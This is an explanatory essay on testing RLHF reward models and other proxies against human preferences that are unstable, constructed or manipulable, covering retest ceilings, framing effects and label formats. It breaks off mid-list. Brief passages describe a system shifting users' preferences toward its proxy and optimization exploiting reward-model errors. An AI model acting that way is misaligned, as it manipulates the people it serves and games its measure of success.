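# Testing a Proxy Objective When Human Preferences Are Unstable, Constructed or Manipulable

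## What does it mean to test a proxy against human preferences, and what does the test take for granted?

In machine learning, a *proxy* is a measurable objective used in place of what people want. Developers need proxies because they can't directly measure how much a person would value an output, and asking a person about every output would take too long. A video site counts clicks, and a shop averages star ratings. A company that trains a chatbot often builds a statistical model of which answers people like, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that model's score. The human preferences that the proxy is supposed to match are the *target*.

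Because a proxy can be wrong, developers run a *validation test*. They take cases that were not used to build the proxy, ask people which option they prefer in each, and compare the answers with the proxy's output. The *agreement score* is the share of cases in which the proxy's output matches the person's choice. Developers usually read a high score as a sign that the proxy tracks what people want. That reading is sound only if preferences behave in certain ways, which are easiest to see by following one proxy from the first human judgment to its use.

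### From a comparison to a selected output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a way to work on problems whose goal is hard to specify. Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can pick the better of two answers.

The data therefore consist of comparisons, in which a language model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person, often a paid labeler, chooses between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking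 a recent source. The person preferred the second. The record contains that choice but no reason for it, so a reader cannot tell whether the person chose it for the correct name, the caution or the extra length. Some interfaces also let the person rate how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

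From these records the developer fits a *reward model*, a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts the next word, has made way for a layer that gives out a single number. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

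Here *x* is the prompt, and *A* and *B* are the two responses. The left side is the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* given that prompt, and *r*(*x*, *A*) is the reward model's score for *A* as a response to *x*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *e* is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If *A* scores one point higher, its probability is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, 0.88. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

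Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points below. Training lowers the average penalty over the dataset. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) points out that this is the binary logit model, which economists have long used to study choice. Rawat also stresses that the fitted score only approximates human preferences, because nobody observes the true reward.

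The developer then validates the reward model by checking how often it ranks comparisons set aside earlier as the labelers did. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the usual measure, which gives one point for every pair in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one and half a point for a tie, then divides the total by the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, 740 correct rankings and 20 ties, the agreement score is 75%. Random guessing would score about 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. It also counts a pair the labeler found difficult as much as an obvious one.

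Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons guards against memorization, because a model that had merely stored its training comparisons would do badly on new ones. But the held-out comparisons are usually a random sample of the same batch, so the prompts and responses differ while nearly everything else stays the same, including the pool of labelers, their instructions, the screen they used and the few weeks in which they worked.

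Once the reward model has passed the test, developers can use it in several ways. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes some of them, including ranking candidate responses to make new training data and scoring a language model's output during reinforcement learning. The simplest is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes *N* separate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the person receives the response with the highest score. The language model does not change.

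Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This can push the language model toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Liu and colleagues explain that developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. A good agreement score is also less useful here than in selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

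In both uses, a reward model replaces a person's judgment. Someone chose between two responses during labeling, and the model's scores now stand in for the choices of people who may never have labeled anything.

### Four assumptions behind a high score

Suppose the agreement score comes out high. To conclude that the reward model will choose what people want, the developer has to infer preferences from answers, and then carry the result over from the day of the test to the months of use. Four assumptions support the inference:

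- The preference exists before the question. The labeler already cares about getting the right president, and the comparison brings that out. If she has no view and clicks because the screen demands a click, then a reward model that predicts her answer has predicted a click. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels are of this kind and record no preference at all.
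- The preference does not depend on the *elicitation method*, which is the way someone asks for it: the wording, the format, the order and the setting. Developers have many methods to choose from. Some show two responses side by side, others ask for a rating of a single response from one to five, and others offer a thumb up or down.
- The preference stays the same between the test and the use. A beginner who liked long explanations in March may find them tiresome by September, when she can program.
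- The system does not change the preference. This would follow from the assumption before it if that one held without exception, but it needs separate treatment because of what happens when it fails. If the beginner simply learned to program, a fresh batch of labels will show how far the proxy has aged. If months with the system altered her taste, the fresh labels will contain the system's own effect.

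Parts of this list appear in the literature under other names. Ghafouri and colleagues treat RLHF as a measurement procedure and say it works when labelers share an understanding of what they are judging, their views persist over time and across contexts, and the interface captures those views without distortion. They grant that many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one response is clearly better, but doubt whether value-laden and ambiguous judgments do.

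In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw a similar list from philosophy and decision theory. They write that matching a system to one person's "rewards" assumes that her preferences are static, complete, acontextual and asocial. "Complete" means that for any two options she either prefers one or likes them equally. Their counterexample is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor like them equally, but a forced choice would still produce a label.

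The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same assumptions. The score *r*(*x*, *A*) depends only on the prompt and the response, so it cannot vary with the day, the form of the question, or what the person has been reading on the system's advice. The formula does allow for chance. A probability of 0.73 for *A* means that the person is expected to pick *B* about one time in four. The formula can therefore accommodate inconsistent choices, but only if they scatter randomly around fixed scores. If the form of the question affects choices systematically, the fitting procedure cannot represent that effect. It either treats the effect as random scatter or includes it in the score as though it belonged to the response.

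These worries apply to ordinary cases, because people's answers are collected under particular conditions. Rawat observes that labelers may be inattentive or strategic, and that a platform's contracts help determine who the labelers are. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labeling changes labelers' own preferences. If it does, building the test alters the preferences it is meant to measure.

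### Unstable, constructed and manipulable preferences

A preference is *unstable* if the same person expresses it differently when asked the same thing again. A woman choosing between two gray paints for her hallway picks the warmer one on Monday and the cooler one on Thursday, looking at the same two cards in the same light. Perhaps she would pick the warmer gray three times in four. The proxy's target is then a tendency, and each answer is one draw from it. A proxy that picks the warmer gray matches her tendency but is still marked wrong on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a tendency can count as a weak preference and be worth training on, as long as it comes from real considerations and not from having no view.

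A *constructed* preference is one that a person forms while answering, so it depends on how the question is asked. Suppose a man is choosing between two vacations, an island with superb beaches at the end of a miserable journey and a pleasant, unremarkable town an hour away by train. If he is asked which to book, he looks for reasons in favor and books the island, but if he is asked which to cross off, he looks for reasons against and crosses off the island. He may give the same two answers every week, but the two questions set different targets, and a proxy that matches the first contradicts the second. In the notation above, the single score *r* would need a subscript for the method of asking. One reason to expect this, according to Tan and colleagues, is that people work out their preferences from more basic reasons and values, so a question that brings different reasons to mind can yield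 a different ranking.

A *manipulable* preference is one that the system under test can change by its own actions. Suppose a music app plays one band to a listener every morning. In January she would have chosen a different band, but by June she asks for this one every day, however the question is phrased. Repeating or rewording the question would therefore reveal no instability or dependence on the method. The app's prediction that she will choose the band is now correct, partly because its playlist helped change her preference, so the target has moved toward the proxy. The definition covers any preference the system can change, whether or not it has done so and whether or not the change is bad for the person. Such a change can be good, as when a teacher changes what pupils like to read.

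A preference can be unstable, constructed or manipulable, or several of these at once. For example, someone who forms a view while answering a question is probably easy for a system to steer, especially if the system also words the question.

All three differ from the familiar problem of a bad proxy for a fixed target. For example, people may consistently want correct answers and dislike padding, but the longer response in the labeled comparisons usually happens to be the correct one. The fitted reward model then gives higher scores to longer responses. It passes the validation test because the held-out comparisons have the same quirk, but best-of-N selection then picks padded responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't guarantee a well-behaved system. The failure may be serious, but the remedy is straightforward. The developer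 collects comparisons in which the longer response is worse, finds that the reward model's scores conflict with the labels, and fits it again. Every new label measures the same preferences, so more labels, and better chosen ones, bring the proxy closer to them.

That remedy helps up to a point with the hallway. A hundred more answers would show quite precisely how often the woman takes the warmer gray, but they would not make her answer on Thursday predictable. With the vacations, a thousand more replies to "Which would you book?" would fit the proxy more closely to that question but leave it just as wrong about which offer the man would cross off. With the music app, new labels can mislead the developer. If they are gathered in June from people who have used the app since January, the agreement score rises whether the app has learned what its listeners like or has changed what they like.

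## How often do people change their answer when asked again, and what does that do to a test score?

Researchers have measured how often people change their answers when asked the same question again. Psychologists call the consistency of these answers *test-retest reliability*. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that most surveys meant to teach AI systems people's preferences ask each question only once.

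### The same patients, up to ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Study One had 30 participants and Study Two had 82. Each person could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices per session. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once in Study One and twice in Study Two. To make the repeats harder to notice, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the facts about them.

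Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion. In one divisive pair from Study Two, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours each could work afterward.

Stability is the share of times a person, shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the divisive pairs, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Study One found less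 instability, partly because almost everyone agreed on two of the pairs meant to be divisive. On the one that did divide people, stability was 89.7%.

These averages cover only the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers, because Boerstler and colleagues dropped everyone else. If the people they dropped were less careful, the true figures are lower. The measure is also biased upward, since a person who tossed a coin for all twenty presentations would score about 59% on average.

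Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In Study Two, people were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

The better explanation is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each fact about a patient, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. People were less stable on divisive pairs whose two scores were close together (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). Nobody asked the participants how hard a choice felt, so difficulty here is inferred from the fitted scores. That inference is slightly circular, because a person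 who wavered on a pair would have pulled its two scores together in the fitting. Still, the result is a problem for anyone building a proxy, because the close pairs that reveal most about where a person draws the line also get the least steady answers.

### Chatbot responses, three days later

The participants who chose kidney recipients had no stake in the outcome, and their task was very different from choosing between two chatbot responses. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected labels more like those developers use. Its 87 participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two responses to each, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

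Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where the original preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) where it was slight.

With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The overall figure is uncertain by at least ten points in either direction, and by more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a change, which lowers the figures. Even so, it is striking that people did not repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments three days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tests its reward model only on strong preferences, which makes the labels steadier but leaves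 out the cases where a personal assistant would most need guidance.

### The highest score a proxy can reach

Suppose a person picks response A over response B with probability *p* each time someone asks, where *p* is at least one half. A proxy that picks A matches a new label from that person with probability *p*, and one that picks B matches with probability 1 − *p*. No proxy can do better than *p* on that pair unless it can predict the person's answer on that occasion. The average of *p* over all the test pairs is the *ceiling*, the highest agreement score any proxy could reach given how much people's answers vary.

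Now compare two labels from the same person. They match if both are A, which has probability *p*², or both are B, which has probability (1 − *p*)²:

$$\text{retest agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For *p* = 0.86, the probability that two of a person's labels match is 0.7396 + 0.0196, or about 76%. A perfect proxy would match a fresh label 86% of the time, ten points more often than the person matches herself, because her inconsistency affects both labels when she is compared with herself but only one when she is compared with the proxy.

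| How often the person gives the usual answer (ceiling) | How often two of the person's labels match |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 86% | 76% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

It is therefore a mistake to treat retest agreement as a ceiling and stop improving a proxy that has reached it. People make a similar mistake with agreement between different raters. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five people judged pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, the average rater sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. *TASTE* calls this rate the "natural upper bound" for a model predicting that majority. It also acknowledges that a model can exceed the rate by being more decisive than the average rater, so the rate is a useful benchmark but not an upper bound.

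The formula also runs backward. If a retest gives agreement *R*, and everyone wobbles to the same degree on every pair, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2R - 1}}{2}$$

If we treat the three-day retest as a plain choice between two responses, *R* = 0.68 gives a ceiling of 80%, and *R* = 0.739, the figure for strong preferences alone, gives 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model agrees with strong preferences 72.8% of the time. That is close to the retest figure of 73.9% but about 12 points below the 85% ceiling, which leaves much more room for improvement than the retest figure suggests.

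But 85% is the most optimistic estimate of the ceiling, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to change their answer. If some people always gave the same answer and the rest tossed a coin, a perfect proxy would match the first group every time and the second group half the time. Two labels from the same person would match at the same rates, so the ceiling would equal the retest agreement of 74%. Actual groups fall between these two cases, so the ceiling for strong preferences is between 74% and 85%. In the kidney study, where stability varied a lot from person to person, accounting for that variation raises the implied retest agreement from 76% to about 80%, while the ceiling stays near 86%.

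The ceiling depends on the test cases as much as on the people. A test set with half easy kidney pairs and half divisive ones would have a ceiling of about 93%. A score of 86% would be the best possible on a set of only divisive pairs but poor on a set of only easy ones, so developers can't compare scores from two test sets without knowing how steady people's answers are in each.

### Correcting a score for unsteady answers

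Unsteady labels also squeeze the scores below the ceiling. If the proxy picks the person's usual answer on a share *a* of the pairs, its expected agreement score is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

If a person gives their usual answer with probability *p* = 0.86, a proxy that always picks that answer scores 86%, and one that never does still scores 14%, because the person sometimes departs from it too. A reward model that scores 75% against such labels is picking the usual answer on about 85% of pairs. Raising that share, *a*, by ten points raises the score by only about seven, so random variation in a small test can hide a real gain.

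Psychologists have long made a similar adjustment to correlations, called the *correction for attenuation*. It applies when the proxy and the people both give numbers, such as ratings. The *reliability* of a set of ratings, written ρ, is the correlation one would expect between it and a second set gathered in the same way. The observed correlation is then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_{\text{proxy}} \times \rho_{\text{people}}}$$

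A proxy that always gives the same output for the same input has a reliability of 1, so its highest possible correlation with people's ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For example, ratings with a reliability of 0.64 correlate at 0.64 with a second set of ratings, but a perfect proxy would correlate with them at 0.80.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses the correction to judge a model that estimates how safe a street looks to pedestrians. Its raters disagreed so much that a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. Averaging about seven ratings per image raised the highest attainable correlation to 0.737. The model's actual correlation was 0.262, a little over a third of that. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the model, though without the correction a reader might blame the raters. The ceiling also depends on the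 number of ratings, and with one per image it would have been about 0.37.

These corrections assume that errors in people's answers are independent of each other and of the proxy's errors. That assumption fails in some common situations. If people are asked again after ten minutes, they may remember their first answer and repeat it. The labels then look more reliable than they are, and the correction is too small. If the proxy learned from labels that share a bias with the test labels, such as favoring whichever response appears on the left, it gets credit for matching that bias, and the correction magnifies the credit.

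The formula for agreement scores also depends on the proxy erring as often on steady pairs as on unstable ones, but proxies probably err most on close calls. Suppose half the pairs have *p* = 0.99 and half have *p* = 0.73, and a proxy picks the usual answer on all of the first half and on 80% of the second. It picks the usual answer 90% of the time overall, but a correction based on the average *p* of 0.86 would give nearly 94%.

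### Random wobble or a real change of mind

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's usual answer stays fixed. But someone who answers differently on Thursday than on Monday may have changed her mind, in which case the new label is right and the old one is out of date. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that answers from only two occasions can't distinguish a real change from random variation around a fixed answer. More occasions help because they show whether answers differ more over longer intervals, as they would tend to if people were changing their minds.

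If a person always has the same probability *p* of giving her usual answer, two of her labels match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², whether they are a day or a year apart. If people really change their minds, more of them will have done so after a longer wait, so agreement falls. With *p* = 0.86, agreement starts at 76%. If one person in five has switched to the opposite usual answer by the sixth month, agreement between the first labels and the new ones falls to about 66%. Plotting agreement against the interval helps distinguish the two cases, because random variation gives a flat line and real change gives a downward slope. The shortest intervals need some caution, because people may remember and repeat their earlier answers, which can also produce a downward slope.

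The modern worry about unstable answers goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's work in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, when coin tosses would have produced 10. Yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, so very little of the movement looked like people gradually coming to new views.

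Converse proposed that some people had firm opinions and the rest had none and answered at random. He called the random answers *non-attitudes*. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly and implied that fewer than one in five Americans held a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less closely. Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the inconsistency in people's answers came mainly from vague questions and answer categories. He found that nearly all of it disappeared once he allowed for that vagueness.

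The two sides of the dispute imply different ceilings on a validation test's score. On Converse's account, a question on which 65% of people repeat their answer has a ceiling of 65%, because the remaining disagreement comes from people with no real opinion to predict. If everyone instead leans toward one answer and is equally likely to stray from it, the same 65% implies a ceiling of 77%. On Achen's account, clearer questions might raise it further. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes a recent paper, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, that found both explanations inadequate. It puts the share of changed answers at 23%, almost the same as in a 1948 study that asked people about their vote a month apart. If better questions have made so little difference in 75 years, rewriting the instructions may not make a developer's labels stable.

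Later evidence supports Converse's flat line more than his explanation of it. Zaller and Feldman note that in studies with three or five rounds of questions, almost all the instability appears to be random. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses a formal model to test, on 183 survey items, whether people update their views or return to answers that reflect settled dispositions. Researchers have since extended the method to more than 500 questions in a large American survey and found that most answers reflect settled dispositions. But people have held most of these opinions for years, and their preferences among chatbot responses may be newer and easier to change.

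Studies of AI-related choices cannot yet show whether people change their answers because their priorities have changed or because they apply the same priorities inconsistently. The three-day retest has only one interval, so its changed answers could reflect either or both. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same choice. In Study Two, they agreed 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for models fitted to the answers of an imaginary person who always followed one rule. Boerstler and colleagues read the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But someone who kept the same priorities for two weeks and applied them a little erratically would also produce models that disagree, so the gap shows that people's answers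 are unstable but not why. Comparing neighboring sessions with sessions far apart would help distinguish these explanations.

### Steady averages, unsteady people

Random changes in people's answers matter much less when the target is a group's preference rather than an individual's. Suppose 1,000 people each prefer one response 60% of the time. If you ask one person twice, the two answers will match only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But the share of the group choosing that response will almost always be between 57% and 63%, and the majority choice will hardly ever change. The individual changes cancel out as long as they are independent, which they would not be if a news story moved everyone's answer at once.

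*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how steady such an average can be. In 258 conversations, 12 annotators compared two placements at a time for an advertisement in a chatbot's response, which could go at the front, early, late or at the end. Ai and colleagues split the conversations randomly into two halves, estimated from each half how strongly people favored each position, and correlated the two sets of estimates. They did this 100 times and adjusted for each half having only half the data. For overall preference, the resulting *split-half reliability* was 0.975 with a label marking the advertisement as sponsored and 0.966 without one.

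Predicting a single judgment was far harder. Across all six questions the annotators answered, the best of eight leading language models matched individual labels about half the time, with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). A small model trained on the human labels reached 50.5% with the sponsorship label and 55.8% without it. Some of that error is surely the models' own, so it does not measure how inconsistent the annotators were. Ai and colleagues warn that split-half reliability is not a ceiling on human performance. It is also a fairly easy test to pass, since each correlation involves only four positions and the same 12 people labeled both halves. The figures show that these annotators' average ranking did not depend much on which conversations were in the sample. They do not show whether another dozen people would rank the positions the same way, or whether any one annotator would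 give the same answer next week.

A *pooled* proxy, which gives one verdict for everybody, can rest on an average like this. Adding more people makes the average steadier, but it can still hide stable disagreement between them. In the kidney pair described earlier, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time overall, while individuals made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time. A pooled proxy could match at most 52.9% of those labels, while a *personalized* proxy, with a separate verdict for each person, could match about 86%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a parallel result for ratings of how similar two AI responses are, which are judgments and not preferences. When the same person rated a pair again, the new rating was never more than one point away on a five-point scale, yet different raters agreed only weakly on overall similarity.

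The ceiling for a pooled proxy needs to account for disagreement between people as well as inconsistency in each person's answers. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates a range for this ceiling, again for similarity judgments, by predicting each participant's answers from the group average. Including the participant's own answers in the average gives an upper bound on the best possible score for a single set of predictions, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

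A personalized proxy targets one person's tendency, so testing it takes repeated answers from that person, and adding more people does not help. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (King, 2025) argues that one extra question is enough to estimate how often answers change across a whole survey in which people choose between described options, much like the kidney pairs. Testing a proxy for one person is harder. With only twenty fresh labels and a ceiling of 86%, a perfect proxy could easily score anywhere from 70% to 100%. The developer can make each label more reliable by asking about the same pair several times and scoring the proxy against the majority answer. If the person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, asking three times raises the ceiling to about 95% and asking five times raises it to about 98%, provided she considers the pair afresh each time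 instead of repeating an answer she remembers.

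## What if the answer depends on how the question is asked?

Repeating a question shows how steady a person's answers are, but not whether the question shaped them. A person may answer each of two questions steadily and still give conflicting answers, like the man who both booked and crossed off the island. A tester can find the conflict only by asking for the same preference in two ways.

### Gambles, epidemics and constructed preferences

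The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran such a test in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94 a play. In the choice task, people picked the bet they would rather play. In the pricing task, they imagined owning a ticket to play one bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Anyone who would rather play the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

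The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion caused the reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they repeated the experiment with real money and tighter controls, and still found them. The usual explanation is that each task draws attention to a different part of the bet. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the $16 prize and reduce it too little for the risk of losing. A choice offers no such starting point, and the near certainty of winning the other bet counts for more.

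A change of wording can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72% of them. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program. If the groups were alike, at least half the people in them would have answered differently under the other wording.

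This is a *framing effect*, and it can be used directly as a validation test. A proxy that always recommends the certain program matches 72% of the labels from the first wording and 22% of the labels from the second.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference on the spot, and that the question influences which method they use. They may adjust a number already in view, go by the attribute that seems most important, or look for a reason that would justify the choice. He drew this conclusion because reversals run mostly in one direction, so they don't look like random slips. If people simply reported a ranking kept in memory, two questions about the same options would produce different rankings only through such slips.

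A rival explanation is that people do have stored preferences, but one of the tasks measures them badly. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) that most reversals arise because people overprice the long shot. This could be a reason for a tester to rely on choices and discard prices, but choices can also change with the wording of the question, as they did in the disease experiment. Slovic's argument is most convincing for complicated or unfamiliar options. Nobody needs to construct a preference for a correct answer over gibberish, but many pairs of chatbot responses are much closer in quality.

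### Ratings and comparisons of AI responses

A developer who collects labels has to decide whether people should rate one response at a time or compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tried both on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen paid workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared two responses and picked the better one or called them equal. For 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues combined the labels of three workers in each format and checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of the pairs.

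Most of these differences were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% were reversals, in which the ratings favored one response and the comparisons favored the other.

Different people used the two formats, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format using a rule that gives half a point when only one of two labels is a tie. By that rule, a fourth worker agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. Ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time by the same rule, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching to another worker. This check is rough because the combined verdicts of two panels should agree more often than one worker agrees with a panel. Format may therefore still have a real effect, but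 the 59.4% cannot be used to estimate it.

Labels from GPT-3.5 give cleaner evidence because the same model labeled every pair in both formats. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, although only 8.9% were outright reversals. Bansal and colleagues also asked some of the human workers for their reasons. In one case, workers who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

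The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People judged the selected responses against those of another OpenAI model on 553 new prompts. When they judged by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The 0.7-point gap could easily be chance with 553 prompts, so a developer would have had a clear reason to choose one reward model over the other only after testing by comparison.

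In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people give both ratings and comparisons. Their 15 experts in traditional Chinese painting worked in panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on its brushwork, color, composition, mood and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs drawn from the same paintings on the same qualities.

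The experts agreed with each other more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. One likely reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s each gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Kendall's *W* measures agreement between experts here, not whether each expert's ratings matched her own comparisons.

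Zhao and colleagues then combined the two sets of labels into one target. They took the order of the paintings mainly from the comparisons, and the meaning of the numbers from paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. An AI model they had trained to score paintings reached a rank correlation of 0.709 with this combined target but only 0.621 with the average ratings. On both targets, it beat the other models they had trained in the same way, so the choice of target here changed how good every proxy looked but not which one came first.

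Comparisons did worse than separate scores in a study of *AI judges*, language models that developers use in place of human labelers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judge compared the responses and about 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, the judge had to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. Separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but in direct comparisons the judges declared ties for only 2% to 7% and picked a winner in the rest.

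The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards. Zhao and colleagues favor comparisons for ordering the paintings because experts agree more when they compare. Tripathi and colleagues favor scores because irrelevant changes of style affect them less. But if a confident tone sways everyone in the same direction, comparisons will agree and still be wrong. Irrelevant features are also easy to identify when the task is to check formatting, but a person saying which answer she prefers may like the confident tone. A question format that hides this would miss part of the preference being measured. Tripathi and colleagues also tested only AI judges, so human labelers may respond differently.

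### Changing people's answers to fit the formula

If the way a question is asked affects the answer, developers can choose a way that suits their proxy. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to move people toward one of two *preference models*, which are rules for how people turn values into choices. The values were points in a simple driving game, where each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. Participants learned the game and then compared short stretches of driving.

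Under the *partial return* rule, people prefer the stretch that earned more points. Under the *regret* rule, they prefer the stretch whose decisions came closer to the best possible play. Suppose two cars start five moves from the goal and each makes three moves. One collects two coins but ends six moves from the goal, and the other drives straight and ends two moves away. The first has −1 point so far and the second has −3, so partial return favors the first. But if both play perfectly from there, the first will finish with 43 points and the second with 45, so regret favors the second.

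The researchers tried three ways of influencing the answers:

- They showed people each stretch's points or its shortfall from perfect play, without telling them to use the numbers. People's choices moved toward whichever rule the numbers belonged to. Each group had about 40 people.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it. This also worked for both rules, with ten people in each group. When people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only partial return carried over.
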